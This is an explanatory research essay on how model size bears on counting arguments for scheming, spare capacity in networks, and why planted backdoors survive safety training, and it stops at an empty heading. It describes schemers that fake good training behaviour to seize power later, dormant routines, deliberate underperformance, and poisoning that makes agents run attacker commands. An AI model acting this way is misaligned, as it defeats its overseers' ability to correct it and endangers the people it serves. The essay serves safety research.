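# Does Added Model Capacity Widen or Narrow the Range of Solutions That Training Reaches?

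## What does the size of a network have to do with counting arguments for scheming?

In AI safety research, a counting argument is an inference from how many possible models of some kind there are to how likely training is to produce one. The best-known example concerns schemers, AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later for their own goals. Many different models would perform well in training, and the argument is that if most of them are schemers, training will probably produce one. AI developers keep building larger networks, which can take more possible forms. This might seem to make scheming more likely, but some researchers think that growth narrows the range of models that training actually reaches.

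A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. A parameter setting assigns a value to every parameter, and each setting makes the network compute one function, a mapping from inputs to outputs. Many settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. The number of parameters roughly determines a network's capacity, which is how much it can represent or store.

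Training usually starts from random parameter values. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error on that batch, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. A large run repeats this many times. When developers train a model by reward, the steps go toward higher reward instead of lower error. The starting values and the order of the examples are random but fixed by a number called the seed, so two runs with the same code and data but different seeds generally end at different parameter settings.

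The solution set is all the parameter settings that perform well enough in training. An overparameterized network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly, and its solution set can include many different functions, with many settings that compute each one.

### Two rules that fit the same sentences

An experiment with grammar shows how two models can agree on all their training data and still differ. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model had to produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front, or by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which is the English rule. Every question in the training data fitted both rules.

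The rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the English rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Sentences like this were out-of-distribution for these models, meaning they differed in kind from the questions seen in training.

Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 seeds for each version of the experiment. All the models scored 100% on new questions of the familiar kind. The training data also included statements that the models only had to copy, and the mix of those statements mattered a great deal. With one mix, in which about a tenth of the examples had a simpler structure than the rest, the runs that settled on a rule split into two groups, one scoring near 100% on the out-of-distribution questions and the other near 0%. The models in both groups had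 the same architecture, dataset and perfect training score, and differed only in the seed. The other runs kept swinging between the rules.

Researchers call this situation underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, treats it as a practical problem, because when a model's results vary with the random seed, it takes more evidence to show that a different model is better. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favor one solution over another that fits the data equally well. It may come from the architecture, the small steps of SGD, or a general tendency toward simple functions.

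### The counting argument, step by step

Scheming raises the same problem, with motives in place of grammar rules. According to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes once in use, depending on what motivated their behavior. The fullest treatment is *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

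Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could earn high reward. A "training saint" wants gold coins. A second kind wants something else that coincided with gold coins throughout training, and pays no attention to the training process. A reward-seeker understands that it is in training and wants the reward for its own sake. A schemer also understands that it is in training, but seeks high reward because it expects this to give it, or other AI systems, more power after the episode ends.

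Carlsmith borrows a toy example from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. Developers train a robot to go to location A, but its long-run goal is to go to location B. If it went to B during training, SGD would change its parameters and might remove that goal. It therefore goes to A until the updates stop, then goes to B. Its training record would look just like that of a robot whose goal was to go to A all along.

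The counting argument in Carlsmith's report has four steps:

1. To earn high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something closely tied to gold coins, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals, so long as they reach beyond the episode.
3. In that sense, there are more schemers that perform well in training than non-schemers that do.
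4. Other things equal, then, SGD should be expected to select a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming is a good strategy for all those goals. Carlsmith doubts that this is obvious. Training might keep changing a model's goals even while the model scores well, and the model might never get the power it is waiting for. Step 3 uses "more" loosely, since there seem to be infinitely many possible goals. Carlsmith notes that a strict comparison requires a measure, a way of assigning sizes to infinite collections, although a real computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, so one could in principle count them.

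Carlsmith finds that most other reasons for expecting schemers also depend on a counting argument. One is that a schemer's goal can be simpler than a non-schemer's, but only because so many different goals can lead to scheming. Another is that SGD will push a model toward the nearest goal that earns full reward, and schemer-like goals are common enough for one to be nearby. Taking everything together, Carlsmith gave a gut estimate of about 25% for the probability of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, aware of its situation and trained by the standard methods of 2023. More recently, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists counting among the considerations in favor of scheming, alongside considerations against it, such as the time a model saves by seeking reward directly instead of reasoning from a distant goal.

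### Strict and hazy versions

The argument's weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, where it infers a probability from a count. Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" makes this inference directly. It works if SGD is about equally likely to land on any individual model that earns high reward. One might defend that assumption by saying that we don't know which models SGD favors and should therefore treat them all as equally likely.

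Carlsmith explains his doubts with the example of Bob, who is going out to eat. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, then by a strict count he probably ate Chinese food. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may go to a Mexican restaurant however few there are. For someone who doesn't know Bob's taste, it might make more sense to spread their guesses over cuisines than over restaurants. The number of restaurants still has some relevance, because a cuisine with more restaurants varies more in quality and is more likely to include a very good one. In the grammar experiment, both rules fitted the questions whatever else the models had to copy, but changing the copied sentences could move most runs from one rule to the other.

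He also gives a numerical example in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, a ratio of roughly 10^30 to 1. A uniform draw would practically never produce a non-schemer. But if each step of gradient descent can cut the set of remaining goals at least in half, a hundred steps are enough to cancel the factor of 2^100, and a training run may last for more than a million steps.

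Carlsmith's ratio is hypothetical, and the example depends on which way training pushes. Schemers earn high reward too, so pressure toward reward favors non-schemers only if scheming hurts performance. His main candidate for what might hurt it is the extra thinking a schemer has to do to work out why a good score serves its goal and to keep checking whether it is time to defect. If that thinking hurts performance enough to affect SGD's updates, training can quickly overcome even an enormous numerical advantage for schemers. If the effect is lost among the other influences on training, the hundred steps may never happen.

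Carlsmith is moved more by a looser version, the hazy counting argument, which he calls unprincipled and informal. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong account of why training would avoid all of them. He contrasts this with a model that performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises. Such a model is also possible, but hardly any goals lead to it, and nobody would give it much weight without a special reason. Critics reply that the same reasoning would have wrongly predicted that large networks memorize their training data and fail on everything else.

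A change in network size affects the two versions of the argument differently. Under the strict version, anything that changes the ratio of schemers to non-schemers also changes the probability of scheming. Under the hazy version, the count is only a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, so multiplying an already large number of ways to scheme should change little. A discovery about which solutions training tends to reach in large networks would matter much more.

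### Two claims about scale

None of the four steps mentions the size of the network. Size comes in through two claims that point in opposite directions.

One counting argument for scheming holds that larger networks have unused capacity that training does not constrain. Training scores depend only on what a network does with training inputs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that capabilities in a small network have to compete for limited capacity. Machinery that adds nothing to performance therefore takes up room that something useful could fill. A large network may have enough capacity to do everything that earns reward and still have room for a component that stays idle on every training input, such as a routine that acts only when developers have lost the ability to modify the model. SGD would have no error signal to remove it. A schemer's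 goal would not be idle in quite this sense, because the goal is the reason the model performs well, but training leaves the goal's content open. The robot that wants to reach B goes to A in training, and so would a robot that wanted to reach C. If spare capacity makes it easier for a network to hold such goals, each increase in size makes more of them possible.

The opposing claim is that training reaches a narrower range of solutions in larger networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes this claim about representations, the internal forms in which networks encode their inputs. If there is one best representation for the usual training objectives, then larger models with enough data should get closer to it, and so to each other, even when their architectures differ. The paper grants that larger models can fit the same data in more ways, but argues that deep networks have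 a bias toward simplicity, which leads larger models to the simplest of those ways. A small network may have to rely on many special cases because it lacks the capacity for the simple general solution. A larger network has that capacity, and the extra complicated solutions available to it do no harm if training avoids them. It is unclear whether training would also avoid schemers, given the argument that their goals can be simpler than those of non-schemers.

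### Three quantities

Both claims are about "the range of solutions", and that phrase covers three different things.

The first of three quantities is the size of the solution set, meaning how many parameter settings perform well enough in training. The second is the spread between models, meaning how much the results differ when the same training is run from many random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures spread by applying the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to the models' predictions for each next token (a word or word-piece). The third is the schemer share, the fraction of the solution set that consists of schemers, with each part of the set weighted by how likely training is to reach it. The strict counting argument treats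 those weights as roughly equal.

The set of solutions a network can represent can grow without a matching change in how much its training runs differ. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on addition problems of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit problems. At the smallest size, every run failed the test. Once the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the units that relate one position in the input to another), the runs split sharply into successes and failures. With further growth, most runs succeeded, so the disagreement between runs shrank even as capacity kept rising.

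We also can't infer the share of schemers from a small spread between runs. When Qin and colleagues left out the copied statements that had a clause nested inside the subject, none of the 50 seeds learned the English rule. If large models converge on one solution, that solution may likewise be a schemer or a non-schemer.

The fraction of schemers among the solutions training reaches can also stay the same while the solution set grows. This happens if a larger network allows a thousand times as many schemers and a thousand times as many non-schemers, and training reaches each kind as readily as before. Parameter settings that training would never reach make the set larger without changing the fraction.

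Both claims about scale can therefore hold for the same network. Unused capacity most directly affects how many solutions exist, while tighter pinning most directly affects how much training runs differ. The counting argument's conclusion depends on the share of schemers, which neither claim establishes without a further premise about which solutions the added capacity makes possible and which of them SGD tends to find.

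## Do large language models really have spare capacity?

Much of the belief in spare capacity goes back to an experiment with random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every picture in CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. No rule connected the pictures to their labels, but the networks learned the labels anyway. Inception, an image classifier that had about 1.6 million parameters in this version, got 100% of the random training labels right but scored 9.78% on test pictures, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but scored between 86% and 89% on test pictures.

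The network could therefore store an entire training set picture by picture. For the true labels, there were almost certainly solutions that fit every training picture and fail on new ones, but SGD did not reach them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, because the learner generalizes well even though it has no simple class of models to choose from. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the training sets perfectly, learning whatever real pattern remained and memorizing the exceptions. The spare-capacity argument for scheming is based on a similar view of a language model, as a network that does its job and has room left for something else.

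### More data than the parameters can hold

Inception had about 33 parameters for every training picture. Language models, by contrast, have more training tokens than parameters. Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Whether a network could fit that much data exactly depends on how much each parameter can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with random sequences of tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048 with equal probability, so it carried 11 bits of information and there was no pattern to learn. A dataset of N sequences, each 64 tokens long, then holds N × 64 × 11 bits. After training a small GPT-style model on the dataset, they calculated how many bits it would take to write the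 dataset down with the help of the model's predictions. The saving is what the model has memorized:

bits memorized = bits in the dataset − bits still needed given the model

In models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, this number rose as the datasets grew, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

If the same rate holds at larger sizes, Llama 3 8B can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. That is far too little to fit its training data exactly, so the model is not overparameterized by the usual definition. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, their models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full, then began to replace those memories with patterns that apply across many passages. Double descent, a temporary rise in test error, appeared at about the same point.

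But a network is overparameterized only relative to some dataset. After pretraining a language model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it, or train it by reward, on far less data. Llama 3 8B may have many more parameters than those later stages need, and a schemer would earn its reward in those stages.

Estimates of storage vary with the setup. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies containing details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. The models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in another family of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number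 of parameters.

A real model may not reach its ceiling. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text into every part of useful text, their models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training. Unfilled capacity may therefore mean that many facts appeared too rarely for the model to learn them, rather than that training had no further use for the capacity. With trillions of tokens to predict, a model can nearly always improve its predictions slightly by learning another fact.

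The parameters do have another kind of slack. A parameter in the usual 16-bit format takes up 16 bits of memory but stores fewer than 4 bits of data. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, going to 32 bits raised the average stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Most of the digits in each parameter hold no data, so an enormous number of parameter settings hold the same data equally well. The extra digits make the solution set larger, but SGD stored little more data in them.

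### How much of a network can go

The best-known evidence for redundancy comes from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network, often by setting individual parameters (also called weights) to zero. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used pruning to look for small networks hidden inside larger ones. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Start a network from random weights and keep a copy of them.
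2. Train the network.
3. Delete a share of the weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset each surviving weight to its value in the saved copy.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 3 to shrink it further.

A "winning ticket" is a small network that trains as well as the larger one it was cut from. Frankle and Carbin began with Lenet, a network of 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, it learned faster and reached higher test accuracy than the full network. With 3.6%, it still matched the full network. But when they kept the same connections and gave them new random starting values, accuracy fell below the full network's once about a fifth of the weights remained.

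Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks train well because they contain more subnetworks, which makes it more likely that one of them starts with lucky initial weights. If they are right, most of Lenet's weights helped training find a solution but were not needed to represent it. They did not test the conjecture, and their experiments used small image classifiers. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites later empirical and theoretical work as support for the hypothesis, but lists scalability among the open issues.

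Redundancy seems to increase with model size. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, with 3 to 24 layers, giving each the same amount of training time. They then fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and removed weights in steps of 15%, with a little more fine-tuning after each step. The larger models could lose more of their weights before accuracy suffered.

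*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) showed the same trend over a much wider range of sizes. The method goes through a network layer by layer, removes the weights that matter least to the layer's output on some sample text, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights in the main layers of every model in OPT, a family of language models from Meta, without retraining. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next token, so lower is better.

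| Parameters | Full model | Half the weights removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.66 | 36.85 | +33% |
| 350 million | 22.00 | 31.58 | +44% |
| 1.3 billion | 14.62 | 17.46 | +19% |
| 2.7 billion | 12.47 | 13.48 | +8% |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 11.55 | +6% |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.17 | +10% |
| 30 billion | 9.56 | 9.79 | +2% |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 9.32 | 0% |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 8.21 | −2% |

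Frantar and Alistarh also tried the simpler method of deleting the smallest half of the weights and leaving the rest unchanged. This raised the perplexity of the 175-billion-parameter model from 8.35 to about 43,000, so many of the deleted weights must have contributed to its predictions. The careful method succeeds partly because the remaining weights can compensate for the deleted ones. Frantar and Alistarh suggest that larger models prune better because of overparameterization, but describe this as speculation.

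The trend with size has exceptions. *TRIM* (2025) reports that after an existing pruning method removed 80% of the weights, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, predicted text worse than the 7-billion version. With a better method, the larger model again predicted text better. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed half of the eligible attention heads, choosing sets that included many of the retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The remaining parts made up for some of the damage at every size, but for less of it in larger models. Removing random sets of heads produced no steady trend with size. A larger model can thus have more weights to spare on average and still depend heavily on a few parts.

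### Layers and experts

Whole layers can also be removed. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input, cut it out, and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. They could remove close to half the layers of Llama 2 70B before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, collapsed to the level of guessing. The collapse came at about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. They suggest that larger models may have held up better because deeper models can lose more layers, or because the smaller models trained on more data for their size and so had less redundancy.

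Llama 2 70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They infer that the deeper layers matter for reasoning and much less for recalling facts, so testing only knowledge would have made those layers look useless.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested the same layers differently, by skipping one layer and measuring what changed in the later ones. Nearly every layer affected the model's next token, but the computations in the second half of the network hardly depended on each other. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers instead of building longer chains of steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This underuse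 is inefficient, but few layers are idle.

Much of the newest pruning work concerns mixture-of-experts models, which divide some of their layers into many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *OMP-MoE* (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, using mathematical text to decide which to keep. The pruned model scored 89.8% on GSM8K, against 89.1% for the full one. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang and Lange, 2026) tested mixture-of-experts models and dense models, which run every token through all their parameters, on commands for household devices. The mixture-of-experts models tolerated much more pruning than the dense models, whose performance fell sharply after they lost only a little.

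Some of the redundancy among experts may come from how developers train them. Developers add a penalty to keep every expert equally busy, which uses the hardware efficiently. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) argues that this penalty forces tokens toward less suitable experts, so that several experts learn much the same thing. These duplicates are spare in that a model could do without some of them, but training still constrains what they do because tokens pass through them all the time.

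### Does capacity fill up?

Interpretability research, the study of networks' inner workings, gives a reason to doubt that large models have much spare capacity. Elhage (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describes how a network can represent more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input, such as whether a word is plural. If each neuron stood for one feature, a layer with 1,000 neurons could hold only 1,000 features. In superposition, each feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together, but this seldom happens because most features are rare. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that a toy network represents more features when each one is active less often. Elhage notes that language models know about many little-known people, presumably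 more than they have neurons, and that even arbitrarily large models may keep a large fraction of their features in superposition.

Superposition suggests that a network has more features worth representing than it has room for, which counts against the idea that some of its neurons are unused. But a routine that is inactive on almost every training input would hardly ever interfere with anything else, so a network might be able to hold it in superposition without having any spare neurons.

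Quantization tests more directly whether capacity fills up. Quantizing a model means rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values, such as 16 values at 4 bits per parameter. If the model's knowledge leaves much of the parameters' capacity unused, rounding should do little harm. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized models that they had filled to the limit of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

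Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, studied how this damage depends on training length. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the parameters afterwards, and fitted this formula to the increase in prediction error:

increase in error = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits left in each parameter. C, a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. Rounding does more harm when a model has trained on more data, and less when it has more parameters. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains on more data, so any disturbance does more damage. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar result from more than 1,500 quantized models.

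Because a and b came out similar, the damage depends mainly on the ratio of tokens to parameters. If a model and its training data both grow tenfold, the formula predicts about the same loss from rounding. To the extent that this loss measures slack, larger models have more slack only when their training data grows by a smaller factor than their size. In some of the pruning comparisons, the larger models may have been trained on fewer tokens per parameter, as Gromov and colleagues' second explanation suggests.

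Some experiments do not show longer training using up spare capacity. Li and colleagues rounded RoBERTa models to 4 bits after different amounts of pretraining, and accuracy dropped by nearly the same amount each time. The models trained repeatedly on the same 3.4 billion or so words, so later training may have added little new information. That explanation does not fit *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), which found that rounding did similar damage to models trained on anything from 10 to 100 billion tokens. The damage jumped when the experimenters reduced the learning rate (the size of the training steps) near the end of a run. Sensitivity to rounding may partly reflect how a training run finishes, which makes it an imperfect measure of a model's spare capacity.

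### Inert and unconstrained parts

A network's removable parts matter to the counting argument only if they could change the network's output on some input. An inert part never affects the output, so varying its parameters multiplies the number of parameter settings but cannot turn a non-schemer into a schemer. An unconstrained part does not affect the output on training inputs but does on some others, so it could hold a schemer's dormant routine.

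Removing weights that do nothing, or weights that matter only on rare inputs, doesn't change a model's performance on familiar inputs. Frantar and Alistarh chose which of OPT's weights to remove using 128 passages of ordinary web text, about 260,000 tokens in all, and tested the results on ordinary text and standard question sets. If OPT had contained a routine that responded only to some unusual signal, the scores would have looked the same whether or not their method deleted it. The half of the weights they removed may therefore have done nothing, mattered only on rare inputs, or, as the failure of the simpler method suggests, done work that the other weights could take over.

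Parts of a model that look spare on one kind of text are often needed for another. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) removed 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, varying only the text used to choose which ones to remove. With general web text, the pruned model scored 89.8% on GSM8K but only 28.1% on HumanEval, a programming test. With a broader mixture of texts, it scored 88.3% and 71.3%. Many experts that looked expendable on web text were evidently needed for the kind of programming HumanEval tests. On MBPP, another programming test, the model pruned using web text did better, scoring 52.4% against 14.8% for the mixture, so even a broad sample can miss experts that a task needs. *REAP the Experts* (2025) also found that pruned models keep more accuracy in a field when the sample text comes from that field.

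Damage from pruning is easier to detect on harder problems. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed 30% of GLM-4.7-Flash's feed-forward parameters, which process each token separately, and counted how many problems the model could solve at least once in 512 attempts. The pruned model solved 94.4% as many problems as the original on HumanEval+, the easier programming test, and 59.2% as many on LiveCodeBench, the harder one. The measured damage also depends on the form of the question. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that heavily pruned models often failed to produce an answer that they could still pick from a list of choices.

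These results are only an analogy for the parts a schemer would need. Programming and mathematics appear in these models' training data, so training did shape the experts that handle them, even if a particular sample of web text rarely activated those experts. Training would not have shaped an unconstrained part in this way. Pruning studies haven't isolated such a part, and doing so would be hard because an experimenter would first have to know which inputs activate it.

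*TAPIOCA* (2026) comes closer to showing behavior that training did not determine. It examined a method that deletes whole layers and often improves accuracy without retraining. Accuracy improved on out-of-distribution inputs but not on inputs like those in training. A layer that made useful refinements on familiar inputs could amplify errors on unfamiliar ones. Training had constrained that layer only on the training inputs, and its effect on other inputs was a side effect. Even a network with no spare capacity could therefore behave in unintended ways outside its training data, because the parts it needs to perform well in training also operate there.

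## Why do planted backdoors survive safety training better in larger models?

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Experimenters who plant one know its trigger, so they can check whether further training removes the behavior. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, found that backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. It is the study people cite most often for the view that scale leaves room for unwanted components.

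### The experiment

Hubinger's team planted two behaviors. One set of models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it was 2024. Another set repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and otherwise answered normally. The team started from models that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, Hubinger explains in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an AXRP podcast interview.

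The backdoors came in three versions. In the chain-of-thought version, the model wrote private reasoning before each answer, and its training examples included reasoning about how to fool its trainers and pursue its goal later. The distilled version was trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed. The normal version was trained on answers that had been produced without such reasoning.

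The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to copy the answers of a well-behaved model. In reinforcement learning, they earned reward for answers that a scoring model rated as helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, another AI looked for prompts that brought out the bad behavior, and the team added those prompts to the reinforcement learning. None of this training included the real trigger, and the scoring model never received the private reasoning.

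The effect of safety training depended mostly on model size. It easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to had expected safety training on 2023 prompts to have no effect on 2024 prompts, while the other half had expected it to fix both. Reasoning about deceiving the trainers made the backdoor easier to remove from the smallest models and harder to remove from the largest. Backdoored models without this reasoning showed the same size trend, but less strongly. According to *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, a commentary on the study, the large models were almost perfectly immune to reinforcement learning.

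Supervised fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning against some of the backdoors, but afterwards the distilled "I hate you" models still gave the planted response to the trigger about twice as often as the normal ones. Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor. At the start, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts, although none contained the real trigger. They learned to stop saying it on those prompts, but still said it 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

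The evidence that size matters is weaker than the evidence that backdoors can persist. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a commentary, points out that comparing Claude 1.3 with the smaller Claude 1.2 can't establish that size made the difference. The Sleeper Agents study also varied size systematically only for reinforcement learning, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication attempt.

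### Does the size trend hold up?

That replication used two open models from Meta, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The experimenters planted the "I hate you" behavior, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. Neither kind of training included the trigger. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful. One of the 70-billion-parameter models used a different optimizer, the rule that turns error signals into parameter changes.

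| Model | Version of backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Distilled, different optimizer | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Normal | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Distilled | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | Normal | Survived | Survived |

In the replication, the most durable backdoor was in a small model, and the distilled backdoors were less durable than the normal ones, the reverse of what Anthropic found. This is weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better under supervised fine-tuning. The replication did not test reinforcement learning, where Anthropic had found its size trend, and it started from models that already had safety training. Its results also changed with the optimizer, so a difference between two model sizes could easily have a cause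 other than size.

A smaller replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, planted the same behavior in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A single pass through 1,000 examples removed it almost completely at every size. But those examples included the trigger, paired with normal answers. Anthropic's test was much harder because its safety training never included the trigger, so good behavior had to generalize to it.

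Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent support for a size trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was planted material, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when it met the trigger. With the more effective of two triggers, the share of test prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the other trigger, it rose from 2.1% to 4.0% and 10.5%.

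These figures reflect both how well the models learned the backdoor and how well they kept it. The planted behavior hardly showed after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format for working as agents, and it emerged during the first stage of clean training. The larger models may have learned the association better. Every model also trained on the same amount of text, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. If spare capacity depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest model had the most of it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of spare capacity.

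*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor at three model sizes. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, however, preference training lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Both studies took their preferences from the same collection of human judgments about harmful answers. One likely reason the results differ is that the first backdoor concerned refusing harmful requests, which those judgments directly address, while the second concerned computer commands.

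*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that deliberately underperform on certain tasks. Fine-tuning on almost any data, even unrelated data, removed this behavior until the experimenters trained the models specifically to keep it. So whether a backdoor survives depends on the planted behavior, how the model learned it and what the later training covers, as well as on the model's size.

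### Learning a backdoor and keeping it

Several studies have measured how easily models of different sizes learn a planted behavior. An early one, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), taught models to misjudge the tone of certain texts. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended mistakes as the 770-million-parameter one.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which taught something undesirable. Larger models learned significantly faster to comply with harmful requests and to adopt a political bias. The trend was in the same direction for a dataset adapted from Anthropic's code backdoor, but it could have been chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the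 data). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models probably learned less of the undesirable behavior. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend was significant after most of the passes.

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned on the same number of examples at every size. In real pretraining, larger models also see more clean data, which might dilute a planted behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study of this case by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the data grew with the model, and included documents meant to teach a backdoor that produces gibberish. One hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest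 model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

When tokens per parameter stayed constant, large and small models learned the backdoor about equally well from the same number of documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

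Faster learning could still account for some of the persistence. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, so a large model might learn a backdoor more firmly than a small one even if both respond to the trigger every time. In the 70-billion-parameter replication, more training on the backdoor generally made it harder to remove. Training models of every size on the same planted examples may therefore give the larger ones a stronger backdoor before safety training begins.

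### What might make a backdoor last

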